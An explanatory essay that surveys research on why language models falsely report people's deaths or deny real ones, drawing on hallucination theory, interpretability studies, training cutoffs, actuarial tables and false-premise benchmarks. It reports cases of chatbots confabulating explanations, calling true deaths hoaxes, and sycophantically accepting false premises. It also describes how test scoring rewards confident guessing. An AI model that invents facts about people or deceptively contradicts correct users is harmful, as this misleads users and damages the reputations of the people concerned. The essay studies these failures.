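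The bound applies to models straight out of pretraining. A chatbot can get below it by abstaining, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that the probability of error can come arbitrarily close to zero with a suitable algorithm and enough good training data. This is compatible with the bound because the proof assumes plentiful data, and there is very little data about obscure people.

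Kalai and colleagues mention in passing that a less notable person's birthday may occur only once in the training text, "e.g., in an obituary". This suggests a connection with the genre prior that they do not pursue. A famous living person has profiles, interviews and encyclopedia entries that cover their life without reporting a death. For many ordinary people, the only account of their whole life is an obituary. If so, a model has fewer facts about obscure people and has also learned that complete biographies of people like them tend to end in a death. Obituaries probably make up a larger share of the text about less famous people, but nobody seems to have counted.

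### How far the argument carries over to deaths

Like the first bound from Kalai and colleagues, the singleton bound gives no information about yes-or-no facts such as vital status, because m equals 1 and the minimum error rate it sets is below zero. A separate theorem of theirs covers multiple-choice questions with exactly one right answer and no option to abstain. For two choices, the theorem sets a minimum error rate equal to the lowest rate at which any model of the same kind could missort right and wrong answers.

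For vital status that floor can be quite low, because "alive" is usually the right answer. If 90 percent of the people users ask about are alive, a model that always answers "alive" is wrong 10 percent of the time, and only about people who have died. A model avoids false reports of death this way only if it picks the likelier answer every time. One that samples answers in proportion to the probabilities it has learned would call about 10 percent of unfamiliar living people dead.

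The theory therefore gives little reason to expect a model that uses the default to claim falsely that a woman has died when asked "Is she alive?" It gives more reason to expect this when the question is "Who is she?", because the model then writes a biography, and a sentence giving a date of death is one of many that could come next.

Researchers noticed the difficulty before ChatGPT existed. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (2021) argues that language models don't recognize when a question has no answer, and so readily give high scores to false answers. *Prompting as Probing* (2022) describes a competition in which models had to name people's places and causes of death, and the right answer was often an empty list because the person was alive.

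The 2026 edition of that competition comes closest to measuring false death claims. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, describe an entry that used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model without retrieval. In one task, systems were asked for the city where each of 100 people had died, although about 40 percent of the people were alive. The organisers' baseline system never abstained, so it gave every living person a city of death.

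Khalil and Mourad added a check for whether the person was alive before asking where they died. They had the model complete a sentence about whether the person was alive or dead 16 times, and gave no city if every completion was "alive". Otherwise, they sampled 128 answers about the city and accepted one only if it made up at least 40 percent of them. They argue that this works because far more text indicates whether someone is alive than where someone died.

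The final system scored 0.57 out of 1 on this task, and its average recall, the share of correct cities it found, was 0.63. The difference gives a rough upper limit on the number of false deaths. If a living person counts as full recall whatever the model answers, since there is no city to miss, then naming a city for that person lowers their score from 1 to 0 but leaves recall unchanged. A difference of 0.06 over 100 people means at most about six such cases, or around 15 percent of the living. The true number may be lower, because naming one correct and one incorrect city for a dead person also lowers the score but not the recall.

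This is my own reading of the published averages, and it concerns a prompt that mentions death, so it can't be used as the error rate on "Who is X?" It suggests that abstention helps a great deal compared with the baseline, but that some false deaths remain even when a system queries the model repeatedly. The same false city can recur because a model may keep guessing the city where the person lives, but it has no similar clue for a date. The averages also combine famous and obscure people. Sorting the living ones by their Wikipedia page views would be a simple way to test whether models make fewer false death claims about famous people.

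The chat version of a model may be worse at this. The chat version of the same Gemma model scored 0.48 on the death task. On a separate test of geographical areas, the original model's samples included the correct answer at least once for 95 percent of the questions, compared with only 69 percent for the chat version. Two other model families lost much less, so the loss depends on how developers do post-training.

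### How models tell known names from unknown ones

Whether a chatbot answers at all depends partly on whether it recognises the name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this recognition inside two small Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong.

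Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. One of the unknown-name features was active on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan." When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smallest model, the model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. Strengthening the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals. In one example, it led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

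The same features affect recall. When the unknown-name feature was strong, parts of the model that normally look up facts about a name paid less attention to that name. The model's statements about what it knew were less reliable. When asked whether it was sure it knew someone or something, the smallest model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, so asking a chatbot whether it has heard of a person may not help much.

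Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) supports these results. It found that Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to answer by default and that familiar names switch this refusal off. Outside the chat format, where the default was absent, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

The most useful example in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" for understanding false reports of death involves two researchers. Claude declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study. But when asked about Andrej Karpathy, who is much better known, it named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features that respond to Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they kept Claude from refusing. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly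 enough, Claude declined to answer about Karpathy too.

Whether a model refuses to answer seems to depend on how familiar the name is, but a correct answer depends on whether the model has the particular fact. If the question is "Who is X?" and the name is only somewhat familiar, the model can still produce a whole biography, and it may fill the gaps with whatever biographies usually include, such as a death.

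The last step is an inference, because neither team traced a false death claim, and Ferrando and colleagues discarded every name that fell between "known" and "unknown", the group that matters most here. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they had to change the features quite strongly to see interesting effects. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, so other parts of the model must contribute to the decision.

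### Unknown, half-known and famous people

These results suggest that false death claims are most likely for moderately famous people, whose names a model recognises but about whom it can recall little.

| Group | Likely reply to "Who is X?" | Evidence from other facts | Evidence on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown people | The chatbot declines | Tests with invented names, artworks and papers | None specific to this group |
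| Half-known people | A biography that is partly right, with invented details and sometimes a death | Tests with obscure but real artworks and papers | Individual cases, mostly from 2023 |
| Famous people | A mostly accurate biography | Higher recall of facts from popular pages | Individual cases, mostly from search systems |

Recent chatbots are fairly good at declining to answer questions about unfamiliar names. In *HalluLens* (2025), a test that includes questions about invented things, Llama 3.1 405B treated only 2.28 percent of one set of these inventions as real. Other models did worse, though larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

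*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) compared models' answers to questions about invented and obscure real artworks and research papers. The real items were works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations, and the question templates were the same for both groups. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and more likely to make something up about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented item leaves no consistent trace in the training text, while an obscure real one leaves enough to encourage a guess. They call this a "dangerous middle zone". The comparison used only 50 questions per category and none about people, but it is the best evidence that models can be more likely to make things up when they know a little about a subject than when they know nothing.

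The known victims fit this description. ChatGPT got most of Tony Polanco's career right before it invented his death, and it had some correct information about Gerard Corbett. But these cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because most people who publish such answers would be half-known even if chatbots made this mistake equally often about everyone.

The source of the invented details is less clear. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that 40 to 70 percent of models' wrong answers named something more popular than the right answer, such as a better-known film director. In 20 to 40 percent of cases, the wrong answer also appeared alongside the subject of the question more often than the right one did. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) disputes that fame alone attracts errors. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61 percent of its 2,925 questions about pairs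 of scientists, but in only 45 to 57 percent of the questions that models got wrong. The paper attributes the errors to specific associations instead, such as those between a scientist and an institution or award. Bernoff's false Harvard degrees look like an error of this kind.

In that study, error rates fell in all eight model settings when at least one of the two scientists was among the most famous 1 percent. In one setting, the rate fell from 10.9 to 5.1 percent.

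When a system falsely reports that a famous person has died, the cause is usually something other than obscurity, as with the false dates in Google's search results for Dave Barry, Sam Altman and Billy Joel. Associations can still mislead a model about someone famous, though. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* describes a model that gave "Warrington" as the place where Alan Turing died, possibly because of news reports about a memorial plaque at 2 Warrington Crescent in London, near his birthplace. Turing was dead, so the model was wrong only about the place.

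## Training cutoffs and what models store about deaths

A model's training text contains few mentions of a death that happened just before the training cutoff, even a celebrity's. In 2023, Matt Mazur's *Exploring ChatGPT’s Knowledge Cutoff* measured this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, whose official cutoff was April 2023. Mazur chose celebrity deaths because the press reports them widely and the dates are easy to check.

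He used USA Today's lists to select 168 celebrities who had died between 1 January 2022 and 1 August 2023. In the prompt, he gave their names and dates of birth, to avoid confusion with namesakes, and asked for each person's date of death, or a blank if the person was still alive. He queried the model 50 times about each celebrity, ten times at each of five "temperatures", a setting that controls how randomly the software picks the next token. He counted dates a day or two off as correct.

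| Month of death | Celebrities | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 13 | 596 of 650 | 91.7% |
| January 2023 | 13 | 501 of 650 | 77.1% |
| March 2023 | 9 | 210 of 450 | 46.7% |

(Mazur reports 44 percent for March 2023, but his counts give 46.7 percent.) The model's answers reflected no information about deaths from 1 April onwards, and changing the temperature made little difference.

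GPT-4 Turbo always gave the right date of death for many people, but only occasionally for others. For Bud Grant, a former football coach who died on 11 March 2023, it sometimes gave the correct date and sometimes described him as alive. It never gave the right date for the composer Ryuichi Sakamoto, who died on 28 March, but the news seems to have come out only on 2 April. The only other person whose date it never got right was the rapper Lola Mitchell, who died on 1 January 2023. Mazur could not explain this result, as the press had covered her death widely.

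Everyone on the list had died, so the test could not produce a false claim that someone was dead. The mistakes were either false claims that someone was alive or wrong dates, and the monthly figures don't separate the two.

### Why knowledge fades before the cutoff

Text about a death keeps appearing for years, in anniversary articles, biographies and revised reference works. A model whose training text stops three weeks after a death has only the first reports and what people wrote while the person was alive. As an invented example, suppose 100 pages a year mentioned a coach for 30 years, and 150 pages reported his death before the cutoff. Fewer than 5 percent of the pages about him would describe him as dead. Those pages are much more explicit than the rest about whether he is alive, so they probably affect the model more than their number suggests, but the model is also trained on a great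 deal of text that describes him in the present tense.

Some of the text that developers collect just before a cutoff is old. *Dated Data* (2024) examined this by measuring perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text, on documents from different months. The month in which perplexity starts to rise is the model's "effective cutoff". For New York Times articles, the paper found that effective cutoffs matched the stated ones. Perplexity rose in early 2020, the date of the last web crawl in the Pile, the public text collection used to train those models.

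The same method gives different results on Wikipedia text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates for 13 models, which missed the real end of the training data by an average of 2.71 years. For OLMo2-7B, whose training data ran to December 2023, the estimate was September 2018. According to *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), the original research attributed such gaps to outdated content in web crawls and failures to remove duplicate documents.

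The difference between newspapers and Wikipedia probably matters for deaths. A newspaper article doesn't change after publication. Wikipedia's editors update a person's article after the person dies, but older copies elsewhere on the web still have "is" in the first sentence. Training text could therefore include many copies of the old version and few of the new one. This is an inference, because the estimates cover Wikipedia text in general, not biographies of people who had recently died.

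A model can also learn of a change and still give the old answer by default. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which replaced many old place names. Most models that had learned of the reform still gave outdated answers to plain questions, but appeared up to date when the question named the reform. If the same happens with deaths, GPT-4 Turbo may have made some of its mistakes about Bud Grant because it failed to recall a fact it had stored, as also happens with less famous subjects.

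### Cutoffs in newer models

Pęzik and colleagues built LLMLagBench to find where a model's knowledge actually ends. It has 1,713 questions about unpredictable events in the news since 2021, roughly seven for each week. One question is about the date on which the actor Adan Canto died, 8 January 2024. The researchers instruct the model to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators. The researchers then use a statistical procedure to find dates at which the average score drops abruptly.

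| Model | Average score before the first drop | Date of the last drop | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 1.67 | January 2025 | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.25 | December 2024 | 95.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.11 | May 2024 | 46.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.72 | September 2023 | 32.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.36 | January 2024 | 12.6% |

The refusal rates are relevant to false claims about whether someone is alive because a model that doesn't decline when it lacks the information will answer without it. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the smaller Gemma model's low refusal rate makes it more prone to confabulate about events after its cutoff. The benchmark doesn't report how often such answers wrongly describe someone as alive or dead.

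Several of these models also lost accuracy well before their stated cutoffs. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, almost two years before Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suspect that the original training data ended around that time and that Anthropic later added a more limited selection of newer text. GPT-OSS-120B's score dropped in September 2023, ten months before OpenAI's stated cutoff of July 2024.

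Asking the model itself for its cutoff is even less reliable. Grok-4's answer was November 2023, a year earlier than the date given by its developer, xAI. GPT-OSS-120B's answer was September 2021. A chatbot's answer is therefore a poor guide to whether its training data could include a report of a particular death.

The online leaderboard where Pęzik and colleagues publish monthly scores includes two models from November 2025 whose scores fall at different rates. Google's Gemini 3 Pro preview dropped abruptly near its stated cutoff of January 2025, scoring 1.71 on events from October 2024, 1.57 for November, 0.63 for December and 0.14 for January. Claude Opus 4.5 declined more slowly, from 1.50 for December 2024 to 1.09, 0.62 and 0.21 over the next three months, and scored zero for June 2025, two months before its listed cutoff. Each month has only about 30 questions, so small changes mean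 little, but the contrast between the two models is large. The long fade that Mazur measured is therefore not inevitable in language models.

### Dick Cheney, Val Kilmer and other false life claims

When someone dies after a model's training cutoff, the direct result is a false claim that the person is alive. Dick Cheney, the former US vice president, died on 3 November 2025, and the news broke the next morning. At about 11 a.m. on 5 November, the columnist Gary Abernathy asked ChatGPT, "What day did Dick Cheney die?" The answer was that Cheney "has not died". Abernathy published the whole exchange in *I asked ChatGPT what day Dick Cheney died*.

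When Abernathy objected, ChatGPT attributed the report to "viral posts and memes." He then sent a link to the New York Times story, and ChatGPT replied that it could not open the page and that no reputable source supported the claim. It then offered to check major news outlets. It acknowledged that Cheney was dead only after a second link, to a Newsweek article.

The offer to check the news suggests that ChatGPT had been answering from its training data, although Abernathy doesn't name the version or its settings. If so, the first answer was merely out of date, and the explanation about memes was confabulation. The question also assumed that Cheney was dead, and ChatGPT rejected that premise. This is good behaviour when the person is alive, but here ChatGPT contradicted a user who was right.

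The Val Kilmer case is less clearly the result of a cutoff. The American actor died on 1 April 2025, and his daughter confirmed his death to the press. 92.9 NIN (2025), a radio station's website, reproduced several Grok posts that called the news a hoax. One read, "No credible evidence shows Val Kilmer has died." According to another, no major outlet had confirmed the death, although the New York Times had reported it.

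According to Grok's answer, the websites Hollywood Life and Mediamass had dismissed the news as false and described his throat cancer as being in remission. With access to such pages, Grok was not relying only on its training text. It probably found, or had been trained on, older material about false rumours and applied it to a true report. In the first hours after a death, old pages can outnumber new ones on the web, just as they do in training text.

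A model's answer can also get worse after a correction, as Grok's posts about Charlie Kirk show. Futurism found that Grok first wrote that Kirk was "fine", then that he was dead, and later that he was "alive and active as of today". Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* reports that Grok had called a post about Kirk's death an apparently satirical "meme". New training data could not have caused such a reversal within a day or so. The replies probably differed because each drew on a different set of posts or sampled a different continuation.

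Chatbots also deny other surprising news. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) describes how Wired asked several chatbots about the American capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Hours after the raid, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." The denial of Cheney's death therefore looks like a general difficulty with events after the cutoff rather than a problem specific to deaths.

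### What happens when the prompt gives the date

A reader told Abernathy that he should always give ChatGPT the current date when asking about recent events. The date could help a model allow for the time since its cutoff, but it adds no information about what has happened since. Even when a model does have the information, adding a date has a limited effect. On one group of questions about Vietnam's abolished administrative units, *ViAdminShift* found that 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer in 89 to 100 percent of cases when no date was given. The other four, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, did so in 6 to 70 percent of cases, which fell to 0 to 38 percent when they were given a date after the reform.

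Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a model can state one current year while its verb tenses imply another. They gave models the opening "In 1960 there", then the same opening with other years, and compared how likely the next word was to be a past-tense verb such as "was" or a present or future one such as "is" or "will". They took the first year in which the present and future forms were together more likely than the past ones as the current year implied by the model's verb tenses. In 13 models that had been pretrained but not trained further, this year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

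Next, the researchers changed the current year given in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. They tried all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. One small model, which they had trained with such prompts, stated the new year correctly 94.6 percent of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7 percent of the time. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, always stated the right year, and its tenses matched for 53.3 percent of the years. Every other model they tried was below 40 percent on tense.

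This may help explain why a chatbot can give today's date correctly and still write about someone who died recently in the present tense. However, Van Adrichem and colleagues used sentences about years and did not test whether a new date changes a model's answer about whether someone is alive.

### From old age to a false death claim

A cutoff could also cause a false death claim about a very old person. Suppose a model's latest information describes a man as 90 in 2024, and the system prompt gives the year as 2026. The model can calculate that he would now be 92. If it has learned how often people of that age die, it may infer that he has probably died, and then state his death as fact.

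The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* makes it possible to check the middle step. It follows 100,000 imaginary people of each sex from birth, using the death rates of 2023, and gives the number still alive at each age. Of the men, 19,063 reach 90 and 13,194 reach 92. The chance that a man who has just turned 90 dies within two years is therefore:

1 − 13,194/19,063 = 0.308

For women, the numbers are 30,504 and 22,732, which give 0.255.

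| Years after the 90th birthday | Men who have died | Women who have died |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 12.9% |
| 2 | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| 3 | 44.3% | 37.4% |
| 4 | 56.4% | 48.5% |
| 5 | 66.8% | 58.7% |

After two years, "probably dead" is the wrong inference, because about 69 percent of the men and 75 percent of the women are still alive. Few younger people die in that time. A man of 41, Tony Polanco's age on the second date that ChatGPT gave for his death, has about a 0.7 percent chance of dying within two years.

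Four years after his 90th birthday, a man is more likely to be dead than alive. That is still a poor basis for saying that a particular man is dead, since a chatbot that declared all such men dead would be wrong about 44 percent of them. A higher probability would reduce the number of errors but would not remove the underlying problem, which is that the table gives the same figure for every man of that age, whether he is dead or alive. Philosophers make a similar point with lotteries. Before the draw, the holder of one ticket in a million can say that it will almost certainly lose, but not that it has lost.

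"He has died" also implies that there is some evidence about this man, such as a report from his family or a newspaper, which a life table doesn't provide. The probability would justify saying something like "he was alive at 90 in 2024, and I have no later information", perhaps with a remark about his age.

A reply that also gives a date of death is much more likely to be wrong. If the 30.8 percent chance were spread evenly over the 730 days of those two years, each day would have a probability of about 0.04 percent. A reply that named a particular day would therefore be wrong more than 99.9 percent of the time, even though the 30.8 percent estimate was sound.

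The exam-like scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise could encourage this mistake. Under such scoring, a model asked about one of the men in the table does best to answer "alive" for the first three years after his 90th birthday and "dead" from the fourth. A model tuned on such tests would learn to state an answer as fact even when its probability is just over one half. The life table is only a rough guide to the people users ask about, since it covers the whole American population and famous people may live longer or shorter than average.

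### Whether the inference from age occurs in practice

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether models infer deaths from the time since their cutoff, and the known cases offer little support for the idea. In 2023 ChatGPT gave Polanco September 2021 as its cutoff. It dated the false deaths of Polanco, Corbett, Dunlop and Dameron to that month or earlier, one as early as 1999. Such an inference should produce deaths after the cutoff, and it should mostly affect the very old, not a journalist of about 40.

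The closest measurement comes from the alive-or-dead check that Khalil and Mourad ran on Gemma 3. They had the model complete a sentence beginning "As of 1 July 2026", almost two years after Google's stated cutoff of August 2024, and included ten worked examples in the prompt, five of living people and five of dead ones. The check raised the system's score on the death task by 0.03 out of 1 and caught cases in which the model consistently named a city of death for a living person.

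Khalil and Mourad don't report results by age, so their test can't show whether the model accounted for the passing of time. Their requirement of 16 unanimous "alive" completions was also sensitive to small probabilities of "dead". If a model gave "dead" in 30.8 percent of completions about a 92-year-old man, in line with the life table, all 16 would agree that he was alive only about 0.3 percent of the time. The system would almost always ask where he had died, and only the 40 percent threshold for naming a city could prevent a false death claim.

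To test directly whether a model uses age and time, researchers could select living people of different ages, with a similar amount of text about each, and ask whether each is alive or dead as of 2024, 2026 and 2034. If it does, the share of "dead" answers should rise with the date, and rise faster for people of 90 than for people of 40. They could then ask "Who is X?" with the same dates to find out whether the model turns a higher probability of death into an invented death. They should also vary the even split between living and dead people in the worked examples, because the split itself could suggest that about half the answers should be "dead".

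### How models encode whether someone is dead

The explanation based on old age assumes that a model lacks information about whether the person has died. Models appear to have this information for well-known people. *Concept Incongruence*, a study of chatbots that role-play historical figures, looked for it in two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, used linear probing. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of prompts about 1,000 dead and 1,000 living people. They trained a simple classifier, the probe, on 80 percent of the people and tested it on the other 20 percent. The probe uses a weighted sum of the activations to predict whether someone is dead. If it succeeds on people who were not in its training data,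 the activations must contain something that separates the two groups.

The probe was nearly 100 percent accurate on Llama when the prompt was "Tell me something about" followed by a name. When the prompt told the model to be the person, as in "You are Marilyn Monroe", accuracy levelled off at about 85 percent. The probe was also less accurate in role-play on Gemma, but the gap was smaller. When asked whether a person was dead or alive, Llama itself answered correctly every time in the ordinary setting and 88.9 percent of the time in role-play.

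A probe could do well at separating dead people from living ones by detecting the period in which they lived, since the dead people in such a sample were probably born earlier. Near-perfect separation therefore does not necessarily mean that the models have a clean internal record of who is alive. A stricter test would compare dead and living people who were born in the same year and had similar careers. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it to write a biography.

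The year of death was much harder to find in the activations. Bai and colleagues used 233 people who had died at least 30 years before the models' knowledge cutoffs. They added a year to the prompt, from one to 30 years before or after the person's death, and trained a separate probe for each distance. The closer the year was to the death, the worse the probe did. For Mark Twain, who died in 1910, the activations would separate 1880 from 1940 better than 1909 from 1911. When the researchers asked Llama directly for the year of death, it was right about 91 percent of the time in the ordinary setting, and 84 percent of the time in role-play when it gave an answer.

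A related experiment on artworks from 1950 to 2020 suggests that this is because the models encode time coarsely, which is enough to place someone in an era but not to fix a date. The probe's estimates of release dates put the works in roughly the right order over the whole period, with a correlation of 0.87, but within single five-year spans the correlations were mostly below 0.3.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the models would act on the information. They had the models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked them about American presidents. A character should not know about presidents who took office after the character's death, yet Llama declined only 18.7 percent of such questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 9.6 percent. Playing the physicist Marie Curie, one model first said it didn't know who the 46th president was, then named Joe Biden after supposedly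 asking Curie's husband.

The refusals increased gradually around the year of death instead of starting there. When the prompt included the year of death and an instruction to compare it with the date of the event, Llama's refusal rate rose by 75.5 percentage points, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell. Llama was evidently much better at using a date of death when the prompt supplied it than when it had to recall the date.

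Bai and colleagues designed these tests for role-play, which limits what they show about false death claims. Living people featured mainly in the first probe. The people in the year-of-death test and the 100 historical figures had all been dead for decades, so a model that always answered "dead" would be right about every one of them. The researchers also ran a test with six living celebrities, including Taylor Swift and Tom Cruise, but they scored answers about presidents, not whether the model described the celebrities as dead. The role-play characters were also famous, so most had far more coverage than someone like Polanco.

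### How often models get dates of death wrong

In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini for biographical details of 1,532 philosophers listed in Wikidata and could match 1,527 of the resulting records. The model gave 1,076 dates of death, of which 787 (73.1 percent) matched neither Wikidata nor DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia.

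All the philosophers were born between 1800 and 1850, so none of them could still be alive. The 73.1 percent figure measures how often a model gave an unsupported date for a death that really happened, not how often it falsely claimed that someone had died.

It also overstates how far off the dates were. The comparison required at least two of the year, month and day to match, so a date with the right year but the wrong month and day failed. For example, the model's birth date for the philosopher Kuno Fischer, 22 April 1824, was counted as not matching Wikidata's, 23 July 1824. But the rule accepted dates with only the day wrong, and a stricter one would have found more errors. Some unsupported dates may be correct, since neither database is complete.

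The task was probably harder because many of these philosophers are obscure and the prompt listed names in batches of 20 without dates of birth, so the model could have confused some with namesakes. Mazur had asked about recent celebrities and gave their dates of birth, which helps explain why GPT-4 Turbo did so much better on deaths in January 2022.

The model's results for dates of birth were almost identical to those for dates of death. Boudourides found that 73.3 percent of the 1,085 birth dates had no support in either database.

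## Questions that assume a death

Unlike "Is he dead?", the question "How did he die?" presupposes that the person is dead. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023) describes a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and a question as a fact with one part missing. "How many eyes does the sun have?" is missing a number, but it also contains a complete claim, that the sun has eyes, which is false. The paper found that language models usually got the relevant basic facts right but still went wrong on questions that contradicted them. A chatbot that names a cause of death may therefore have stored the information that the person is alive.

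Both stages of training favour an answer. When people ask how someone died, that person is usually dead, so a cause tends to follow the question in the training text. Post-training then rewards replies that human raters like. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues, who partly blame such ratings for sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

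A question about how someone died is evidence that the person is dead, so trusting it is often reasonable. Suppose that one in ten of the people users ask about is dead, and that users ask for a cause of death fifty times as often about a dead person as about a living one. About 85 percent of the people in such questions would then be dead. A model with no other information would be right to assume the person is probably dead, but it would have no basis for naming the cause.

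### Tests with false premises

Questions with false presuppositions are fairly common. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) attributed about 21 percent of the unanswerable questions in one dataset to presuppositions that a system could not verify. *CREPE* (2022) found false presuppositions in 25 percent of questions from online forums. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) examined 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found false presuppositions in about 13 percent. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 8 to 21 percent.

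*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of how models respond to questions with false premises, which made up a quarter of its 500 questions. One asked in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he did not play. A model got credit only if it pointed out the false premise. In April 2023, Google's T5 and PaLM models did so at most 1.6 percent of the time. GPT-4 scored 66.9 percent when only the main answer counted. When any invented detail meant a fail, the best score was ChatGPT's 42.7 percent, so a chatbot could evidently reject the premise and still make something up.

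*MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) contains 700 multiple-choice questions whose false premises are harder to spot because the questions require several steps of reasoning. The right choice was always "I do not know". In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it 46 percent of the time and GPT-4o 23 percent.

In the largest recent study, *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned each of about 13,000 true, false and mixed claims about health, science and general knowledge into queries at five strengths of presupposition. The examples below apply these levels to the death of an imaginary living novelist.

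| Level | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Asks for information | Is she still alive? |
| Mild | Tentatively suggests the claim | I think she died. Is that right? |
| Unequivocal | Assumes the claim and usually that evidence exists | Which reports confirm her death? |
| Writing request | Asks for a text that supports the claim | Write an article about her death. |
| Writing demand | Insists on evidence or citations | Write an article about her death and cite the obituaries. |

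Models with reasoning switched on failed to challenge between 26 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 42 percent (GPT-OSS 20B) of the false claims on average across the five levels, and between 37 and 70 percent at the strongest level. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 points. It also made the models less likely to stay neutral, so their wrong answers tended to be more confident. These figures describe models available in December 2025. Most of the claims came from a game in which players try to write deceptive statements about Wikipedia articles, so models might catch a plain false claim that someone has died more easily.

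Models differ widely in how often they challenge a flawed question. Arena, a site that compares AI models, tested 88 model configurations on 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. The share of answers that clearly rejected the question ranged from 2 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 91 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the three graders. Extra reasoning often made no difference or lowered the score. Arena concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense. However, recognising a nonsensical question doesn't require any facts about a particular person, so a high score is only weak evidence that a chatbot would question the supposed death of a little-known journalist.

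Some replies neither accept nor reject a premise. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which covers five languages, found that models often respond ambiguously to users' factual errors.

False deaths are rare among the published examples in this research. One question in *MultiHoax* correctly treats Abraham Lincoln as having been assassinated, but makes a false claim about his combat record. *Reverse Question Answering* (2024) had models write questions, and Claude Opus asked how old Jonathan, the world's oldest tortoise, was when he died in 2022, although he was still alive. The closest thing to a direct test is still the competition on places of death that Khalil and Mourad entered.

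Wang and colleagues found that methods that get models to catch more false presuppositions in questions also make them reject more true ones. On one set of questions built from database facts, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 93.7 percent of the false presuppositions, but also 23.7 percent of the true ones. If 1,000 questions contained one presupposition each and 13 percent of these were false, the model would, at those rates, catch about 122 of the 130 false ones and wrongly reject about 206 of the 870 true ones. When a question correctly presupposes that someone has died, rejecting the presupposition can lead a model to claim that the person is alive, as happened with Dick Cheney.

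### Requests for lists of the dead

In 2024 several people asked Microsoft's chatbot Copilot which notable people had died that year, and its answers included the broadcaster David Attenborough and the actor William Shatner, who were both alive. Windows Central's *Don't listen to Microsoft Copilot* reports that Attenborough had written to a school in Leicestershire that week. When someone asked Shatner if he was okay, he joked that he was not, because he had just read about his death. The site's reporter repeated the question and got a list that mixed living people with people who had died in earlier years.

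Many notable people died in 2024, so the question had no false premise, but it assumed that Copilot could name several of them. Once a reply has started a list, another entry is a likely continuation, and a list of two names looks like a poor answer. As Kalai and colleagues argue, the tests that developers use reward a guess over a blank. A model with few recent deaths in its training text will soon run out of real ones, just as GPT-4o ran out of facts in long biographies. The most plausible names left are those of very old celebrities, such as Attenborough, who was 98, and Shatner, who was 93.

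Models are therefore more likely to wrongly report such people as dead when asked for a list of deaths than when asked about one person. A model asked only about Attenborough can draw on many recent sentences that describe him in the present tense. When it has to list names, it chooses from everyone it has learned about and favours people who seem likely to have died, whether or not their deaths were reported. Listing people who died in earlier years may be a milder form of the same error, since models place dates of death only roughly.

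Longer lists are also more likely to contain a mistake. If each entry has a 95 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, a list of ten has about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one mistake.

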